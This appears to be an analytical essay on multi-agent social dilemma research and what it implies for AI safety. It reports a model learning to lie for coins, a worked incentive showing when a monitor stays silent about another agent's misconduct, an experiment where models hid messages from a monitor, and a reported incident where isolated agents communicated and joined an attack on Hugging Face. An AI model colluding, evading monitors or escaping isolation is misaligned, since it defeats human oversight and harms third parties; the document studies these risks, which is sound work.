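The habits that models learn from human text make less difference than one might expect. The models initially tended to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but ordinary training removed this tendency. Models also learn something about reciprocity from human text. When Piche and colleagues instructed a model with no training on the games to play tit for tat, it did so fairly well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it only had to copy the other player's last move. The same kind of instruction did not produce robust cooperation in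 the two splitting games, where the model had to judge whether a request for coins or hats had been fair.

Language lets agents coordinate without inventing a way to do so from scratch, as small networks must, and deceive others without being skilled at the game itself. How training affects these abilities depends on the reward. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, models trained on whole games such as Avalon, in which some players hide their allegiance, did particularly well at inferring hidden roles and predicting what others would do next. They learned to steer other players' decisions in separate tasks that rewarded this directly. In Trust-and-Split, the 7-billion-parameter model learned to lie because a false claim about rock, paper and scissors brought it more coins, although the game did not reward lying itself.

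## What these results can say about the safety of advanced AI

Most AI safety research examines one system at a time, for example to see whether it tells the truth and refuses harmful requests. Some researchers argue that systems that pass such checks can still do harm together, and that experiments with learning agents in social dilemmas can help prevent this. There is good evidence for the danger, but much less evidence that these experiments would help.

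### The proponents' case

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, proposed a field of research on how people and machines can improve their joint welfare. The paper distinguishes this from alignment, the problem of giving a machine the preferences its user intends. It calls alignment "vertical" because the user's wishes take priority over the machine's, and cooperation "horizontal" because several parties have interests that count. For example, a self-driving car might make room for another car only if that car can credibly commit to moving on instead of staying in its lane. Dafoe and colleagues wanted this research to start before many deployed systems came to depend on poor conventions.

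*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways groups of agents can fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may end up worse off than they need to be, and agents may cooperate when people need them to compete. Social dilemmas are failures of the second kind. One of the paper's examples is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. If every assistant did this, few people would find a table.

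*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that individually safe systems can fail together. In one task, either a single agent or a team of nine built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients at $4,000 each, an average of $1,080 across all 100.

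Teams tended to sacrifice more of the safety goal than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. With two less capable models, the difference was 5 points or less. Agents in teams kept to their own parts of the program and often left the safety of the whole to others. Group chats and reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have another write down the safety requirements.

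This supports the claim about danger if the single agent's balance between lives and cost is the right standard. But the task was not a social dilemma, because the agents shared one goal and none gained by neglecting safety. Clear responsibility solved the problem without any change to the agents' rewards.

The research on social dilemmas would contribute in other ways:

| Claimed contribution | Result it would rest on | Main weakness |
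|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Small networks trained on their own reward defected, and language models later did the same | The language models played only two-player games |
| Tests with unfamiliar partners | Melting Pot exposed prosocial agents that defectors could exploit | Researchers designed the partners |
| Measures of how severe a conflict is | The self-interest level differed between games | Estimates depend on the map and the training procedure |
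| Training methods | Advantage Alignment taught language models to cooperate and to resist greedy partners | It worked for one model family, and some runs failed |

In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet really transferred peer incentives or opponent shaping to language models. Piche and colleagues have since done this for opponent shaping, in three small games.

### Simple agents as models of advanced AI

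The agents in most of these experiments are poor models of current AI systems. They start with no knowledge and choose among a few moves for an exactly defined reward. Yet researchers often connect such results to AI in general. In *Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games*, Geng, Barfuss and Chen derive equations for a large population of Q-learners that play two-player games with their neighbours. They write that their work provides insights for designing "cooperative and resilient AI". The equations may describe these learners very well, but language models do not learn by updating a small table of values.

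The best reply is that the field's central result carried over to language models. Ordinary training made them greedy, as it had done to small independent learners, although the language models started with more cooperative habits.

More specific results may not carry over to advanced AI, since some do not even carry over from one grid game to another. Larger networks, for example, made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. A researcher would have to know which game a situation resembles before predicting what more capable AI systems would do in it.

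The warning about greed also depends on how developers train their models. Piche and colleagues write that developers currently train agents as if other agents were a fixed part of the environment. Their experiments show what may happen if developers start training agents together, each for its own reward. They are weaker evidence about an assistant that has never trained in a social dilemma. In Malenfant's experiment, two Claude models that had not trained on the game often protected another agent even when this lost them points.

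### Whether alignment would be enough

Aligning each AI system with its user may be enough to make the systems cooperate with one another, without separate training in cooperation. Most people do not want an assistant that cheats on their behalf or ruins something they share with their neighbours, and an assistant that understood this would avoid doing either.

This is plausible when users care about the other people involved, but it fails when their interests conflict. If four people play the public goods game and each tells a perfectly obedient assistant to finish with as many coins as possible, all four assistants keep everything, and everyone ends up worse off than if all had given. Hammond and colleagues likewise write that aligning agents with different people does not prevent conflict between those people. Capable assistants could even make a dilemma worse by removing practical limits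 on selfish behaviour. For example, few people would spend an afternoon phoning every restaurant in town, but an assistant could book a table at each one in minutes.

People also have ways to settle such conflicts that their assistants could use. When Tewolde and colleagues let language models agree on binding payments, the models came much closer to full cooperation than they did through repeated play, without any training in the games. This suggests that enforceable agreements may do more for cooperation than cooperative training does. Dafoe and colleagues include commitments and institutions in the field of cooperative AI, so the result mainly affects which part of that field deserves the most effort.

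### Why an owner would install a cooperative agent

Many of the methods that produce cooperation change every agent's reward or require agents to report their rewards honestly. Rival developers have little reason to agree to either. Hammond and colleagues concede that changing agents' objectives is unlikely to help when self-interested companies develop the agents independently.

An owner who installs a generous agent may also earn less than one who does not. In Trust-and-Split, Piche and colleagues found that greedy agents earned more than agents trained on summed reward, whichever kind of partner they had. But a pair trained on summed reward earned far more than a greedy pair. Owners choosing between the two kinds therefore face a Prisoner's Dilemma.

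Agents trained with Advantage Alignment change this choice. If the partner also has an Advantage Alignment agent, an owner earns 11.6 points a round more with one than with a greedy agent. If the partner's agent is greedy, the owner earns only 1.3 points a round less. The owners now face a Stag Hunt, and installing the cooperative agent is better if the chance that the partner has one too is above about 10%.

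This answers much of the objection, at least in this game. Advantage Alignment also requires no data from rivals, because a developer can train copies of its own model against one another, and the finished agent does not need to see its partner's reward. But a greedy agent still earns 5.7 points more than an Advantage Alignment agent against a partner that always cooperates. If such partners outnumber the Advantage Alignment agents by more than about two to one, a greedy agent again earns the most. It is also uncertain whether agents trained separately by two companies would recognise each other's attempts to cooperate.

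### What a test score can establish

Safety depends partly on situations that nobody has tested, including encounters with agents that look for weaknesses. A good benchmark score is weak evidence about how a system will behave in them. Littman's soccer policy won most of its games until he trained a challenger to beat it. Results can also vary between tasks. Srinivasan and colleagues found that Mythos Preview had the largest gap between single agents and teams on one task and the smallest on another.

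Benchmarks such as Melting Pot and Concordia are more realistically used to find failures than to certify that a system is safe, because one clear failure is enough to show that a method is not robust. To support stronger claims, researchers would have to check whether the tests predict behaviour outside the laboratory, and Hammond and colleagues call for such studies.

### Cooperation against the people agents serve

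Cooperation between agents can also harm others. Dafoe and colleagues warn that agents can use cooperative skills to exclude others, and that some of these skills are closely related to coercion. Hammond and colleagues call unwanted cooperation between AI systems "collusion". Pricing algorithms that keep prices high are the standard example, but collusion could also undermine safety measures in which one AI system checks another.

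Suppose a monitor gets 1 point for reporting another agent's misconduct, and the other agent loses 3 points when reported. A selfish monitor reports the misconduct. If the monitor instead gives weight α to the other agent's reward and 1 − α to its own, it does better by staying silent when α is above 1/4. Cooperation becomes worthwhile at the same weight in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1. A designer who made all agents care about one another would therefore also give the monitor a reason to stay silent.

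Agents may also find ways to conceal their cooperation. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which one model tried to hide a message for another in ordinary-looking text while an equally capable model monitored the text. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, while the older GPT-2 could not do it. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, so these figures are probably a poor guide to what they could do.

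Research on reciprocity may help designers prevent collusion, because it identifies what cooperation depends on, such as agents being able to recognise one another. Designers can try to remove these conditions, but there is little research on how well this works. Hammond and colleagues cite studies in which researchers reduced collusion between trading or pricing algorithms by making them learn separately or by allowing only larger price steps.

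### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a test found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), these agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined because they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

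The training experiments bear on this only indirectly. Many of the agents shared the aim of passing a test they could not pass honestly, so they could gain from sharing information without giving anything up. That is closer to a coordination problem than to a social dilemma. Some agents did risk failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which fits the definition of cooperation. But the agents that recruited them often looked for those with little budget left, so the sacrifice may have been small. METR also found a few agents exchanging favours, as research on reciprocity would suggest for agents that can identify one another and keep in contact.

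Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say what caused the behaviour. One researcher told METR that some of the agents' training had taught them to collaborate with other agents, but METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training. The agents may also have treated requests from others as instructions. No experiment on social dilemmas distinguishes between these explanations. METR's account of the agents' motives is also uncertain, because METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts and found errors in their work.

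Even so, the incident weakens the case for making agents more cooperative in general. The agents cooperated readily without being asked, and the people responsible for them did not want them to. A useful training method would have to teach agents when to refuse to cooperate, including with copies of themselves. Reciprocity does not teach this, because a reciprocating agent responds to how its partner treats it, regardless of what the two of them do to others.

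### Evidence from systems in use

The Hugging Face incident happened during a test, and most of the agents came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. There is less evidence from systems in ordinary use, and the strongest of it is about pricing. Hammond and colleagues report that the spread of pricing algorithms raised profit margins by 28% in German markets with two competing petrol stations, and that researchers have documented collusion between algorithms on the largest online marketplace in Belgium and the Netherlands.

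Piche and colleagues give an example of a dilemma over a shared resource. Programs collecting training data for language models competed to download material from small code-hosting websites, and their combined traffic took some of the sites offline. This resembles the overgrazed pasture but does not show that the programs had learned to be greedy, since programs downloading at a fixed speed chosen by their owners would cause the same damage.

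We lack evidence about assistants that act for different people and meet repeatedly. To test the field's claims, researchers would need records of such meetings and comparisons between groups of deployed agents that differ only in how their developers trained them. They would also need to trace specific behaviour back to training. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants investigators of future incidents to ask whether copies of a model colluded and whether specific reinforcement learning runs caused the misbehaviour. Answering the second question would require training records, which developers hold.
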